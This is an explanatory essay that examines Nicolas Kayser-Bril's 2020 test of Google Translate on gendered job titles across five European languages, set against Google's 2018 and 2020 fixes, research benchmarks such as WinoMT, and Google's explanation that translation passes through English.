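# Nicolas Kayser-Bril on gender bias in Google Translate for European languages

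## Grammatical gender and Google's first fixes, 2018 to April 2020

In *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* (2020), the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril reported that Google Translate often changes the gender of job titles when translating between German, French, Italian, Spanish and Polish, usually from female to male. Google attributed the errors to bridging, or translating through a third language, usually English. Kayser-Bril was then a reporter for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making and campaigns for democratic control over it (*Automating Society Report 2020 Deutsche Ausgabe*, 2021, team pages). He is now its Head of Journalism.

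By then, Google had announced two fixes for gender bias in its translations, in December 2018 and April 2020. The way the five languages mark gender helps explain why neither fix changed Kayser-Bril's examples.

### How job titles carry gender

Grammatical gender is a system in which nouns belong to classes such as masculine and feminine, and articles and adjectives must match them. German has three classes (masculine, feminine and neuter), while Spanish and Italian have two (Guarino, 2023, *Gender-neutral Language in EU Secondary Legislation*). For most objects, the class is purely grammatical. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, gives the example of the moon, which is masculine in German and feminine in French. For people, the class usually follows the person's gender. A French shop assistant is "le vendeur" or "la vendeuse",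 and a Spanish one is "el vendedor" or "la vendedora". German forms "die Präsidentin" (the female president) with the ending "-in", and a woman who runs a department in Poland is a "kierowniczka".

In languages with grammatical gender, other words have to agree with the noun, so several words in a sentence can show a person's gender. Savoldi and colleagues compare the English "He/She is a good friend" with its Spanish equivalent, in which the pronoun, article, adjective and noun can all show gender, and with the Turkish "O iyi bir arkadaş", in which no word does. English is between the two. It has "he" and "she" and a few pairs like "actor" and "actress", but "president", "nurse" and "historian" can refer to anyone.

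Some nouns in gendered languages, called common-gender nouns, have one form for women and men, as most English nouns do, and only the surrounding words show which is meant. In Italian, "il presidente" is a man and "la presidente" is a woman. But the article becomes "l'" before a vowel, so "l'insegnante" (the teacher) can refer to either. A translation that uses "l'insegnante" therefore cannot get the gender wrong, however the system produced it.

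The generic masculine, the use of a masculine form for a mixed group or for a person whose gender is not stated, causes more trouble. In Kayser-Bril's opening example, Google Translate rendered the German phrase "vier Historikerinnen und Historiker", which names female and male historians separately, in Spanish as "cuatro historiadores". Kayser-Bril glosses this as four male historians, though a Spanish reader could also take it to mean a mixed group. The translation is not exactly false, but it drops the explicit mention of women that the German writer took care to include. Many people object to the convention for that reason. The European Parliament's guidelines on gender-neutral language, in a passage that the news site Lovin Malta reproduces, acknowledge a common perception that the convention discriminates against women, and note that most languages with grammatical gender have developed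 ways around it. In any case, the convention does not justify replacing one particular woman's title with a masculine form.

### Guessing a gender and losing one

Two different things can go wrong here, and public discussion of "gender bias in translation" often runs them together.

The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" describes a doctor without stating their gender, because the pronoun "o" can mean he, she or it. An English translation normally needs "he" or "she". This is called gender ambiguity, where the source text does not state a gender but the target language requires one. Human translators face this too. Savoldi and colleagues cite the cook in Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, whose gender the book never gives; translators into five languages with grammatical gender had to make the character a man or a woman. A machine that always picks "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses is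 guessing along stereotyped lines.

The ending of the German noun "die Präsidentin" identifies a woman, so the system did not have to guess. Italian has a feminine form, yet Kayser-Bril got "il presidente". This is a failure of gender preservation, which means keeping the gender stated in the source text. The complaint predates his article. Savoldi and colleagues recount that Londa Schiebinger, writing in 2014, had run an interview with herself through a commercial system, which referred to her by masculine pronouns despite several feminine mentions in the text.

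The two faults may well share a cause, since a system trained on text in which most presidents are men will favour masculine translations in both cases. But they need different remedies. Showing both a feminine and a masculine version works well for "o bir doktor" but would work poorly for "die Präsidentin", because the user would have to restore the gender that the source already specified.

### What researchers had measured by 2019

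The best-known early study of how Google Translate guesses gender is *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018). The researchers took 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and put each into a simple gender-neutral sentence, equivalent to "he/she is an engineer", in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Turkish, Chinese and Swahili. They then translated the sentences into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns. Averaged over languages and occupations, 58.9% of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one. The researchers could not extract a pronoun from the rest. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the male share rose to 71.6% and the female share fell to 4.2%. Healthcare was more even, with 49.6% male and 23.3% female. Results also varied by language. Malay sentences were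 given a male pronoun 88% of the time, while Basque ones were mostly given a neutral one.

Prates and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the software merely reflects a workforce in which many jobs are done mainly by men. They counted a male default as bias only if it was stronger than the employment figures would justify. Women's share of employment, averaged over the occupations, was 35.9%, about three times the share of female pronouns. The employment figures are American, which is a little odd for sentences in Yoruba or Estonian, but the gap is wide enough that another country's figures would probably not close it.

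Later translation systems have also favoured masculine forms. *Translate With Care* (2025) reports that Google Translate chose "he" 75.3% of the time and "she" 19.5% in cases where choosing either would indicate bias. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT 5, favoured masculine job titles when translating from Basque into Spanish and French.

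*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced the standard test for whether a translation loses a gender stated in the original. The test set, WinoMT, has 3,888 English sentences, nearly all of which reveal a person's gender through a pronoun. Half of the gendered roles fit the stereotype and half go against it. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so a correct Spanish translation needs "la doctora". The researchers translated every sentence into eight languages with grammatical gender, then used software to find the word for the person in each translation and determine its gender from its form. Native speakers checked this procedure by marking the gender by hand in 100 samples for each system and language. They agreed with the software 87% of the time on average, and with one another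 90% of the time.

Stanovsky and colleagues tested six systems, four of them commercial. The test did not include Polish. Google Translate's results for the four target languages that also appear in Kayser-Bril's article were as follows.

| From English into | Correct gender (%) | Lead of masculine over feminine roles | Lead of stereotypical over non-stereotypical roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
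| German | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |

The last two columns give differences in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls both when a system misses cases and when it raises false ones. Accuracy near 50% is roughly what random guessing would achieve. Other systems also scored low. The best result for any system and language was Microsoft Translator's 74.1% on German, and most were far lower. When the researchers added "handsome" before mentions of men and "pretty" before mentions of women, Google's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. The pronouns already gave the same information about gender as the adjectives, so the improvement suggests that the system relied more on the associations of single words than on sentence structure.

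WinoMT tests a harder task than translating "die Präsidentin", where the noun itself carries the gender. To translate WinoMT's sentences correctly, a system must work out whom "her" refers to, which people manage about 95% of the time and software much less reliably. The test's source sentences are also all English and artificial. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) points out that checking whether the gender in the output matches the source does not show whether a system used the context or relied on a stereotype that happened to be right. WinoMT established that Google Translate loses stated genders, but how often it does so when the source noun is already feminine was still unknown.

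### The December 2018 feature

On 6 December 2018, three months after Prates and colleagues had put their paper online, Google announced that Translate would show both a feminine and a masculine translation in some cases, a feature it calls gender-specific translations. Prates and colleagues welcomed the change and said they could not tell whether their work had played any part. Kuczmarski (2018) explained in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that the service learns from hundreds of millions of translations found on the web, and had always offered one result per query even where both a feminine and a masculine version were possible. It tended to choose the masculine for "strong" and "doctor" and the feminine for "nurse" and "beautiful".

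The feature had two parts, one much harder than the other. For single words translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, Google added gender information to its dictionary, so a user who typed "surgeon" saw two entries. This part did not cover phrases, as Kayser-Bril later found with "the developer". The feature handled whole sentences only from Turkish into English, and at launch it worked only on the website.

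For the sentences, Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes a procedure in three steps.

1. The system detects whether the Turkish query is gender-neutral. A list of pronouns will not do, because Turkish can leave the pronoun out: "Biliyor mu?" means "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" without any word for the person. Google therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on thousands of examples that human raters had judged. It estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous.
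2. If the query is neutral, the system generates a feminine and a masculine translation, along with a default one. To make this possible, Google had sorted its training data into sentences with feminine words, with masculine words and with neither, and put a marker for the desired gender at the start of the input. With the marker in place, the model produced the requested gender 99% of the time.
3. A final check decides whether to show the pair. The feminine version must be feminine, the masculine one masculine, and the two must be identical in every other respect. If one has "really" where the other has "actually", the user sees only the default translation.

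The third step rejected many translations because the feminine and masculine versions came from separate requests to the model and often differed in some trivial way. The feature appeared for only around 60% of eligible queries (its overall recall). Johnson's description of the final step as "quite conservative" is fair, because Google preferred showing one possibly biased translation to showing two that did not match.

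If a query states a gender, the classifier labels it as not neutral in the first step, and Google Translate skips the later steps and returns the default translation.

### The April 2020 method

When Google extended the three-step procedure to English-to-Spanish translation, its most popular language pair, the low recall became harder to accept. Each new source language also needed its own classifier and a lot of data to train it. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) announced the Spanish extension and a different method for translating into English.

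The new method first produces a single translation as usual, then looks for gender-neutral source phrases that became gendered in English. If it finds any, a second model, the rewriter, produces the same sentence with the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else has changed. Because the second version is an edit of the first, the two rarely differ in other wording.

Google had no existing sentence pairs to train the rewriter on, so it generated millions by swapping the pronouns in English sentences. Because "her" can become either "him" or "his", a language model trained on English text picked the more plausible candidate. The resulting rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time. The approach suits English particularly well because changing a person's gender in an English sentence mostly means changing a pronoun. In Spanish or Polish, nouns, articles and adjectives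 would also have to change.

Google used the method to offer two versions of translations from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, and to replace the earlier system for Turkish. Average precision was 97%, meaning that when the service showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

To express the progress in one figure, Google introduced a measure that it named "bias reduction". If *b*₀ is the share of translations in which the old system is biased and *b*₁ the share for the new one, then

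bias reduction = (*b*₀ − *b*₁) / *b*₀

Google measures the reduction in bias relative to the starting rate. In its example, a system that goes from biased 90% of the time to 45% has a reduction of 50%. By this measure, bias fell by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, and the reduction for Turkish rose from 60% under the old method to 95%. Johnson does not give the starting rates. A 90% reduction would leave a bias rate of 9% if the old system was biased 90% of the time, and 1% if it was biased 10% of the time.

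What *b* includes matters more for Kayser-Bril's examples. Johnson defines bias as "making a gender choice in the translation that is unspecified in the source". In one respect this is stricter than the standard of Prates and colleagues, who accepted a male default as long as it did not exceed men's share of the job. Google's definition counts every unprompted "he", even for an occupation in which nearly everyone is a man. But it covers only cases where the source leaves the gender open. "Die Präsidentin" specifies a woman, so translating it as "il presidente" is not bias in this sense, and a system that did so every time could still score a reduction of 100%.

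Google's choice of languages had the same effect. Every pair it covered in 2018 and 2020 had English on one side, and the source was always English or a language without grammatical gender. French, Italian and Spanish appeared only as targets, and German and Polish did not appear at all. Neither fix was aimed at a gender specified in the source text, and neither covered translation between any two of Kayser-Bril's five languages.

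## The 2020 experiment: 440 translations between five languages

Kayser-Bril's experiment tested Google Translate on job titles whose noun or article shows the person's gender, translating between languages other than English. This is an easier task than WinoMT's, but Google Translate still got 182 of the 440 translations (41%) wrong.

### How the test worked

Kayser-Bril translated 11 occupations, each in a feminine and a masculine form, from each of the five languages into the other four. That makes 440 translations (11 × 2 × 5 × 4), with 20 for each gendered form of an occupation. A typical phrase was an article and a noun, such as "die Präsidentin", with no surrounding text. Three in four EU citizens speak one of the five languages natively.

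The script in AlgorithmWatch's published code and data, *Google Translate Audit*, sent a list of phrases to Google Translate through Tor, a network that hides where a request comes from, and saved the results in a database. AlgorithmWatch then checked and corrected the data by hand, because some valid translations were not on its list. Many jobs have more than one name. For example, a female boss in Polish can be a "kierowniczka" or a "szefowa", and a program that listed only one of these words would count the other as a mistake.

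AlgorithmWatch also dropped one occupation, computer scientist, from the final analysis because the Italian "l'informatica" can mean either a female computer scientist or the field of computer science. If Google Translate had translated it as the field, the result would have looked like an error without revealing anything about gender.

The 440 results are not fully independent of one another. They come from 110 source phrases, each translated four times, and a system that misreads a phrase will probably get it wrong in several languages. The experiment also covered only eleven occupations, compared with the 1,019 that Prates and colleagues took from official statistics. A different choice of jobs could have made the 41% figure much higher or lower.

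### Women's titles and men's titles

According to Kayser-Bril, the "vast majority" of the errors were feminine forms that Google Translate turned into masculine ones. The overall error rate therefore understates the problem for women. Half of the source phrases were masculine, so a system that always chose the masculine would make at most 220 errors in the 440 translations, and Google's 182 errors are not far below that.

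The article does not give a figure for "vast majority". If nine in ten of the errors were feminine titles made masculine, about 164 of the 220 feminine phrases, or roughly three in four, lost their gender. If the share was eight in ten, about two in three of the feminine phrases lost their gender.

Kayser-Bril notes that when Google Translate got a feminine title right, it was often because the target language had a common-gender noun, such as the Italian "l'insegnante" (teacher). It is reasonable to count these translations as correct, since they do not mislead anyone, but they do not show that the system preserved the person's gender. Without them, the failure rate for women would be higher.

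A single article can determine whether a translation is correct. The Italian nouns "presidente" and "insegnante" each have the same form for men and women. To translate "die Präsidentin" correctly, Google Translate only needed to put "la" rather than "il" before "presidente", but it used "il". "L'insegnante" avoided this problem because "l'" is used for both genders.

Of the 11 occupations, Google Translate did best with shop assistant, translating 33 of 40 phrases correctly. From French to Spanish, it correctly translated "la vendeuse" as "la vendedora" and "le vendeur" as "el vendedor". A common-gender noun cannot explain these results, because the Spanish forms differ. Google Translate got at least 13 of the 20 feminine phrases right, since it made only seven errors in total for shop assistant. For the other ten occupations, it made 175 errors in 400 translations, or 44%.

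Kayser-Bril also found that Google Translate correctly translated the Polish "kierowniczka", which he glosses as a female director, into all four target languages. It gave masculine translations for the equivalent titles in the other languages (German "die Chefin", Italian "la capa", Spanish "la jefa" and French "la cheffe"). He concludes that the errors "are not systematic, showing that they can be fixed". The Polish result shows that Google Translate could produce a feminine title for this job in German, French, Italian and Spanish, so a missing word in the target language was not the obstacle. It does not show why this one word succeeded where the others failed, so it leaves open how hard a fix would be.

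### Stereotypes or a masculine default

The remark that errors "are not systematic" seems to contradict the article's subtitle, in which Kayser-Bril accuses the service of "systematically" changing the gender of words that go against a stereotype. The two are compatible if "systematically" means that the errors mostly go in one direction and "not systematic" means that they do not happen every time. The results support both claims.

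The part about stereotypes needs more evidence. A system with only a masculine default would translate women as men in every occupation, including nursing, and would never translate men as women. A system that followed stereotypes would make errors in both directions, giving female presidents a masculine title and male nurses a feminine one. Stanovsky and colleagues measured the two tendencies separately and found both in Google Translate, in proportions that varied by language.

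Kayser-Bril's best evidence for stereotyping is the German "der Krankenpfleger" (the male nurse), which became "l'infirmière" (the female nurse) in French. French has a masculine form, "l'infirmier", and a system that preferred the masculine would have used it. But errors of this kind were a small minority. Errors affecting women were much more common, and could come from a masculine default, from stereotypes about the jobs on the list, or from both. The total of 182 doesn't separate the two causes, but comparing female nurses with female presidents would help, since a pure default would affect both equally.

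The results do not support the conclusion that male nurses fared as badly as women in general. Readers could easily draw that conclusion from the headline, "Female historians and male nurses do not exist", because it gives the two kinds of error equal weight.

The historian example also differs from the rest of the experiment because "Vier Historikerinnen und Historiker" names a group of women and men, whereas the titles that Kayser-Bril discusses from the experiment each refer to one person. The Spanish translation was "cuatro historiadores", and he reports similar results in Italian, French and Polish. He writes that "Female historians are simply removed from the text." The feminine noun is gone, but the Spanish phrase can still include women as a generic masculine. A translator who wanted to keep the German writer's emphasis could have written "cuatro historiadoras e historiadores". The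 example is a good opening because the missing word is easy to see, but the error is milder than calling a female president "il presidente".

### Errors marked "verified"

Google Translate marked 68 of the 182 wrong translations, or 37%, as "verified". A Google spokesperson declined to tell Kayser-Bril precisely how the company awarded the label, but said it meant that "several volunteers in the Google Translate Community" had reviewed a translation and agreed that it was correct.

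If that is accurate, several people approved each of these errors. Google's instructions to volunteers suggest how this could happen. In *Check translations*, an undated help page, Google asks them to choose a tick for "a correct meaning" and a cross for an incorrect one, and reminds them that a phrase may have many correct translations. A volunteer who saw "il presidente" next to "die Präsidentin" might well decide that the translation named the right job and tick it. Some Italian speakers use the masculine title for a woman in that office.

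The volunteers also had little context to work with. In an FAQ for them, Google agreed that translating without context "can sometimes be nearly impossible", and advised them to provide the translation they would want to see as users. Google also said it used ratings to help choose between possible translations when it was unsure which was better, so mistaken approvals could have influenced which translation people saw, as well as the label next to it. The process may have changed by 2020, because the FAQ describes Google Translate as a statistical system with 90 languages and so dates from before the switch to neural translation in late 2016. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2018), a civil liberties group, had already raised a similar concern, arguing that the millions of people who helped to train the service had also passed on their biases.

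Google told Kayser-Bril that it was improving its detection of "low-quality contributions" with automated scoring and periodic knowledge checks. These measures should catch careless or malicious volunteers, but they would be less likely to catch conscientious ones who consider a masculine title acceptable for a woman, because those volunteers would agree with one another.

One of the "verified" translations rendered the French "le chef" (the boss) as "der Führer", a word with strong Nazi associations. Google blamed bridging. Bridging could explain how the system produced the word, but not why several volunteers would have approved it.

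The article does not report how many of the 258 correct translations also had the label. If the proportion was the same as for the wrong translations, about 96 had it, and the label did not help users tell whether a translation was right. If nearly all of them had it, the label was somewhat useful but still unreliable. In either case, seeing "verified" next to a wrong title gave users an extra reason to trust it.

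By the end of March 2024, Google had switched off the Contribute feature, which let people suggest translations. Google (2024) said in *What's new in Google Translate* that speakers' suggestions had often helped when the feature launched, but that its systems had since improved significantly. Users can still send feedback on individual translations.

### "The developer is a woman"

Kayser-Bril separately tested Google's gender-specific translations, a feature launched in 2018, from English into French. For "developer", Google Translate gave both "le développeur" and "la développeuse". For "the developer", it gave only "le développeur". Every sentence he tried also came out masculine, including "the developer is a woman", though he does not report how many he tried. Under the heading "Window dressing", he writes that it is "unclear whether such efforts were made in earnest".

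In the result for "the developer", Kayser-Bril had found a real limit of the feature, but Google had stated that limit from the start. Kuczmarski had promised two translations from English into French only for single words, and the extension to whole sentences that Johnson announced in April 2020 did not include French.

It is still a severe limit, because a feature that works for "developer" but not for "the developer" helps people who use Google Translate as a dictionary but does little for those who use it to translate text. The criticism of its scope is therefore fair. The suggestion that Google was not in earnest is harder to support. Kayser-Bril says only that the 2018 feature translated from English, and leaves out the harder parts of Google's work, which were handling whole sentences from Turkish and developing the new method of April 2020. Google would have had little reason to do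 that work if it cared only about appearances.

The translation of "The developer is a woman" shows a more serious fault. The sentence states the person's gender, so the system should have used "la développeuse". A French speaker might accept "le développeur est une femme" as grammatical, but Google Translate had just produced the feminine noun when translating the single word. Because the source is English, the error cannot have come from using English as an intermediate language. WinoMT had measured this kind of failure in 2019.

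Kayser-Bril says he ran this test "over two years after the changes were deployed". Google announced the feature on 6 December 2018. The AI Incident Database, which keeps a copy of his article, dates it only to 2020, and the text mentions an event from May of that year. The article therefore came out between 17 and just under 25 months after the launch, and "over two years" is correct only if it was published in the last weeks of December. The exact timing doesn't change what the test found, though a shorter gap would give Google slightly more excuse.

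### How many people the errors reach

Kayser-Bril ends by arguing that Europeans "can hardly escape" Google Translate. Since an update in April 2019, Google's browser, Chrome, has offered to translate pages in foreign languages as soon as a user opens them. About 250 million people, or one in two EU citizens, use a phone with Google's Android system and cannot remove Chrome unless they bypass the phone's restrictions. He suggests that many of them probably use Google Translate, "perhaps unwittingly".

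The 250 million figure is the number of people who have Chrome on their phones, and only some of them will let it translate a page. Fewer still will translate between two of the five languages in the experiment, since much of what Europeans read in a foreign language is in English. A very large number of people could still see errors like these, but the article does not include a way to estimate how many.

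Chrome translates whole web pages, while the experiment tested short phrases on their own. Kayser-Bril acknowledges that his results may not apply to web pages or longer texts, and that Google Translate sometimes gets the gender right when nearby words are feminine. An article about a female president would probably contain several such words, so its error rate could be well below the one he measured. But web pages also contain menus, photo captions and staff lists, where a job title often stands alone, much as it did in the experiment.

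Chrome offers its translation even when a website has an official version in the user's language. A Google spokesperson told Kayser-Bril that the company cannot detect such websites, that it prefers to be helpful by always offering a translation, and that users can turn the prompt off. A reader who accepts the offer on a site with its own Italian version could see "il presidente" where the site's translator had written "la presidente".

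## Why gender is lost when translation passes through English

Google Translate uses bridging, which means it translates the source language into a bridge language, then translates the result into the target language. Google told AlgorithmWatch that it did this because a system needs a large volume of the same sentences in both languages to learn to translate between them, and such paired texts often do not exist. When the bridge is English, a feminine word for "nurse" becomes a noun that fits anyone, and the gender is "lost".

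### From "Krankenpfleger" to "infirmière"

In Kayser-Bril's example of the male nurse, the first step translates "der Krankenpfleger" as "the nurse", which doesn't indicate a man. The second step translates only the English words into French, which needs a masculine or feminine noun. The result is "l'infirmière", presumably because "nurse" mostly corresponds to the feminine noun in the texts the system learned from. Similarly, "die Präsidentin" becomes "the president" in English and then the masculine "il presidente" in Italian.

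When bridging through English loses the gender marked in the source text, the system has to guess it. Bridging itself does not favour men or women, so the tendency to make presidents male and nurses female must come from the training data.

This account also fits the historians example, since "vier Historikerinnen und Historiker" naturally becomes "four historians" in English, which would normally be translated with a masculine plural in Spanish, French, Italian and Polish. Longer texts can fare better because English pronouns carry gender. If a German article about a female president is translated into English with "she" and "her", the second step can use those pronouns to choose feminine forms. That may be why Kayser-Bril sometimes got correct results when nearby words were feminine.

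Google gave the same explanation for "der Führer". Its system translated the French "le chef" (the boss) as "leader", and "leader" as "Führer". Each step is defensible, but together they produce a word that no competent translator would choose for a boss, especially as the ordinary German word is "der Chef". This error doesn't involve gender, since both titles are masculine, but it is still useful evidence because the intermediate English word explains an otherwise very odd choice.

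### Evidence from outside Google

Anyone who reads the languages can test for bridging. *How GT Pivots through English*, a page on Teach You Backwards, a website that assesses Google Translate, describes a test with a passage from the newspaper *Le Temps*. The tester translated it from French into German in one request, then again in two requests, going through English. The German versions were nearly identical and shared a serious mistake. The French passage means that we now know we should tell our daughters they can become what they want. The English version reversed this to "we know better than to say", and both German versions had the same reversal, including the one requested straight from French. Both also changed "une astronaute", in a sentence about girls' ambitions, to the masculine "ein Astronaut".

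The last sentence of the passage differed more between the two versions, and the site does not explain why. But it reports that speakers of other languages have confirmed the pattern in dozens of cases, and it lists only three known pairs that Google translated directly: Catalan and Spanish, Czech and Slovak, and Korean and Japanese. Kayser-Bril's experiment used none of these pairs.

In the doctoral thesis *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove (2019) reports giving Google Translate the Bulgarian sentence "Щастлива съм" ("I am happy") in May 2019. The adjective shows that the speaker is a woman, but the French translation was "Je suis heureux", which a man would say. Vanmassenhove guessed that the system used a bridge language, most likely English, in which "I am happy" suits any speaker. One sentence cannot establish the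 cause, but the guess agrees with what Google told AlgorithmWatch the following year.

Google researchers Freitag and Firat (2020) listed three drawbacks of bridging in *Complete Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*: errors accumulate over the two steps, translation takes twice as long, and a bridge language with few word endings, like English, can lose important information such as gender. They added that most modern translation services used bridging.

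### What strict bridging predicts

Google's explanation can be checked against the experiment's totals. Write *e*(*x*) for the English translation of a source phrase *x*, and *t* for the translation from English into the target language. The user then sees *t*(*e*(*x*)). If the feminine title *f* and the masculine title *m* have the same English translation, then

*e*(*f*) = *e*(*m*), and so *t*(*e*(*f*)) = *t*(*e*(*m*)).

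Both titles get the same translation, so it can be right for at most one of them, unless the target noun and its article are the same for both genders, as with "l'insegnante".

The 440 translations consist of 220 such pairs. If every translation passed through a gender-neutral English noun, at most one translation in each pair could be correct, or 220 in total, unless the target language used the same noun for both genders. Google Translate got 258 right, so both the feminine and the masculine translation were correct in at least 38 pairs.

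Some English nouns do carry gender, and Google had said only that most do not. Shop assistant, the occupation with the best results, is a likely example. The French "la vendeuse" can become "the saleswoman" and then "la vendedora" in Spanish without losing its gender. Strict bridging would allow 20 correct translations out of 40 for this job, and Google Translate had 33, so shop assistant alone accounts for 13 of the 38 extra correct answers. The Polish "kierowniczka", which came out feminine in all four target languages, may have a similar explanation. English has the rather dated word "manageress", and if the system used it for "kierowniczka" but used "boss" for "die Chefin" and "la jefa", only the Polish title would have kept its gender. This is a guess, but it would explain a result that otherwise looks arbitrary.

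That leaves 25 extra correct answers among the other ten occupations. Common-gender nouns could explain many of them, since each one in a target language can correctly translate both the masculine and feminine titles from all four source languages. Seven such nouns would be enough, and Kayser-Bril names one, "l'insegnante". Volunteers' ratings may account for some of the rest. Direct translation between some language pairs could too, but the tests by Teach You Backwards make that unlikely for these languages.

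The totals are therefore compatible with bridging in the looser form that Google described, but they do not prove it, because a direct system with a strong bias toward masculine titles would also get close to half of the translations wrong. A better test would be to check whether the feminine and masculine titles received the same translation for each occupation and language pair, although a direct system that ignored the feminine ending would produce the same pattern. The second step certainly had a strong masculine bias, as WinoMT had shown with English sources.

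### Changing the bridge language

If English loses the gender because its words do not mark it, a bridge language that does mark it should preserve it better. Cabrera and Niehues (2023) tested this by comparing English, German and Spanish as bridge languages in their own translation systems, using 278 sentences translated from French into Italian. Every language pair in the training data included the bridge language, so the system saw French and Italian paired with that language but never with each other.

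They also tried zero-shot translation, in which one multilingual model translates directly between two languages without having seen paired examples of them in training. This removes the intermediate text but keeps the same training data, so it separates translating through English from relying on English data, which Google's explanation combines.

Cabrera and Niehues measured how accurately each system kept the gender and how much better it did on masculine forms than on feminine ones, which is called the gender gap. The results for words that agree with the speaker, such as the adjective in "I am happy", were as follows.

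| Method, French to Italian | Gender gap |
|---|---|
| Bridging through English | 0.61 |
| Bridging through German | 0.63 |
| Bridging through Spanish | 0.36 |
| Zero-shot, model trained on pairs with English | 0.58 |

German has three grammatical genders, but its adjectives have no gender ending after the verb "to be", which helps explain its poor result. A woman who says "je suis contente" in French would say "estoy contenta" in Spanish and "sono contenta" in Italian, while in German both women and men say "ich bin zufrieden". For these adjectives, German loses as much gender information as English does. Spanish keeps the ending on adjectives but loses it in some past tenses. The French "je suis allée" (I went, said by a woman) becomes "he ido", which a man could also say. This probably explains part of the gap that remained with Spanish.

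These results support Google's account of the mechanism, but the bridge language must mark gender on the particular word being translated, not just have grammatical gender in general. For job titles, German would probably do much better than 0.63 suggests, because the noun itself marks gender, as in "die Präsidentin".

The zero-shot result counts against bridging as a full explanation. Without any English text in the middle, the gap fell only from 0.61 to 0.58, a very small difference on a test of 278 sentences. Training a model on French and Italian only through their pairings with English evidently does little to make it preserve genders that English does not express. Cabrera and Niehues reduced the masculine bias of zero-shot translation with changes meant to make the model's representations of sentences depend less on the language. But removing the bridge alone, with the same training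 data, would have done little to keep Kayser-Bril's president female. The size of the effect in Google Translate could well be different, because Cabrera and Niehues did not test Google's system and used whole sentences about a speaker rather than isolated job titles.

### Whether paired texts were scarce

Google's reason for translating through English was a shortage of paired texts. Such texts were plainly scarce for many of the world's languages, but the explanation is much less convincing for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Polish. All five are official languages of the European Union, whose institutions employ professional translators.

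By November 2019, researchers at Facebook had found tens of millions of paired sentences for these languages on the open web. In *CCMatrix*, Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2019) represented each sentence as a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers in any language, and then searched for close matches. They found the following numbers of pairs, in millions.

| | German | Spanish | Italian | Polish |
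|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 50.0 | 70.9 | 46.2 | 21.1 |
| German | | 38.8 | 29.5 | 20.5 |
| Spanish | | | 44.3 | 19.6 |
| Italian | | | | 14.7 |

Polish had more matched sentences with French, German and Spanish than with English (16.0 million). This comparison favors the other languages because the researchers searched only one snapshot of the web for English and ten for the others. A computer matched the sentences, so some pairs will be wrong, but a system trained only on them set a new record for a single system translating between German and French on a standard news test. Schwenk and colleagues remarked that translating through English can be a poor choice for German and French, since both languages have many word endings.

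Google also had the means to build direct pairs. Freitag and Firat noticed that a German sentence and a Spanish one can be paired if they have the same English translation in two separate collections. For example, "Bleib sicher" and "Mantente segura" both correspond to "Stay safe". From public collections they obtained 2.5 million German-French pairs, 2.3 million German-Spanish pairs and 10 million French-Spanish pairs. Applying the method to Google's internal data for 112 languages produced training examples for all 12,432 combinations of source and target. Direct pairs do not guarantee correct genders, however. In the example above, "segura" addresses a woman, while "sicher" could address anyone.

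They then trained one model on all the pairs from the public collections and compared it with bridging using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Between French, German and Spanish, the new model scored 2.8 to 4.2 points higher than bridging in every direction. For French into Spanish, even a model trained only for that pair did better than bridging, with 32.5 points against 29.1. Tan, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, had also found that direct translation beats bridging between similar languages, such as those in the same branch, even with much less direct data. BLEU covers the whole sentence, so these gains don't show how many feminine titles would have survived.

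Google had a more practical reason to use English. A service with 100 languages has to cover 9,900 directions, but only 198 if it translates everything through English. Each new language then adds two directions instead of 200. Zero-shot translation was not good enough to replace bridging at the time. In Freitag and Firat's tests, it scored 21.2 points from German into French, against 29.0 for bridging. Bridging was a sensible default for a service of this size, but a lack of data did not force Google to use it for the ten pairs in Kayser-Bril's experiment.

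### "Digital colonialism"

Kayser-Bril put Google's statement under the heading "Digital colonialism" and introduced it by writing that stereotypes enter translations "because Google optimizes translations for English". He added that several unnamed experts agreed that machine translation researchers were not very concerned with other languages.

Researchers had made much the same complaint. *Pivot-based Transfer Learning for Neural Machine Translation between Non-English Languages* (2019) calls machine translation research "biased towards language pairs including English" and attributes this to the ease of collecting texts. It notes that systems usually translate French into German through English, yet treats the pair as one with plentiful data. In *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (2020), Fan, Bhosale and colleagues wrote that the focus on English did not reflect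 how people use translation. They built a model at Facebook to translate directly between 100 languages, which gained more than 10 BLEU points on pairs without English. That work and Freitag and Firat's, both published in October 2020, also show that large companies were by then working on the problem.

Kayser-Bril is less accurate in his other evidence, that the Association for Computational Linguistics did not tell reviewers for its annual conference until May 2020 that they could not reject a paper solely for being about a language other than English. The guidance from that month came from a different conference, EMNLP, which a special interest group of the association organises. *Advice on Reviewing for EMNLP* (2020) reproduces part of it and links to the original post of 17 May. Reviewers for the association's own 2020 meeting had finished by then. ACL 2020's *Intructions for Reviewers*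 set a deadline of 7 February and contains no rule about languages.

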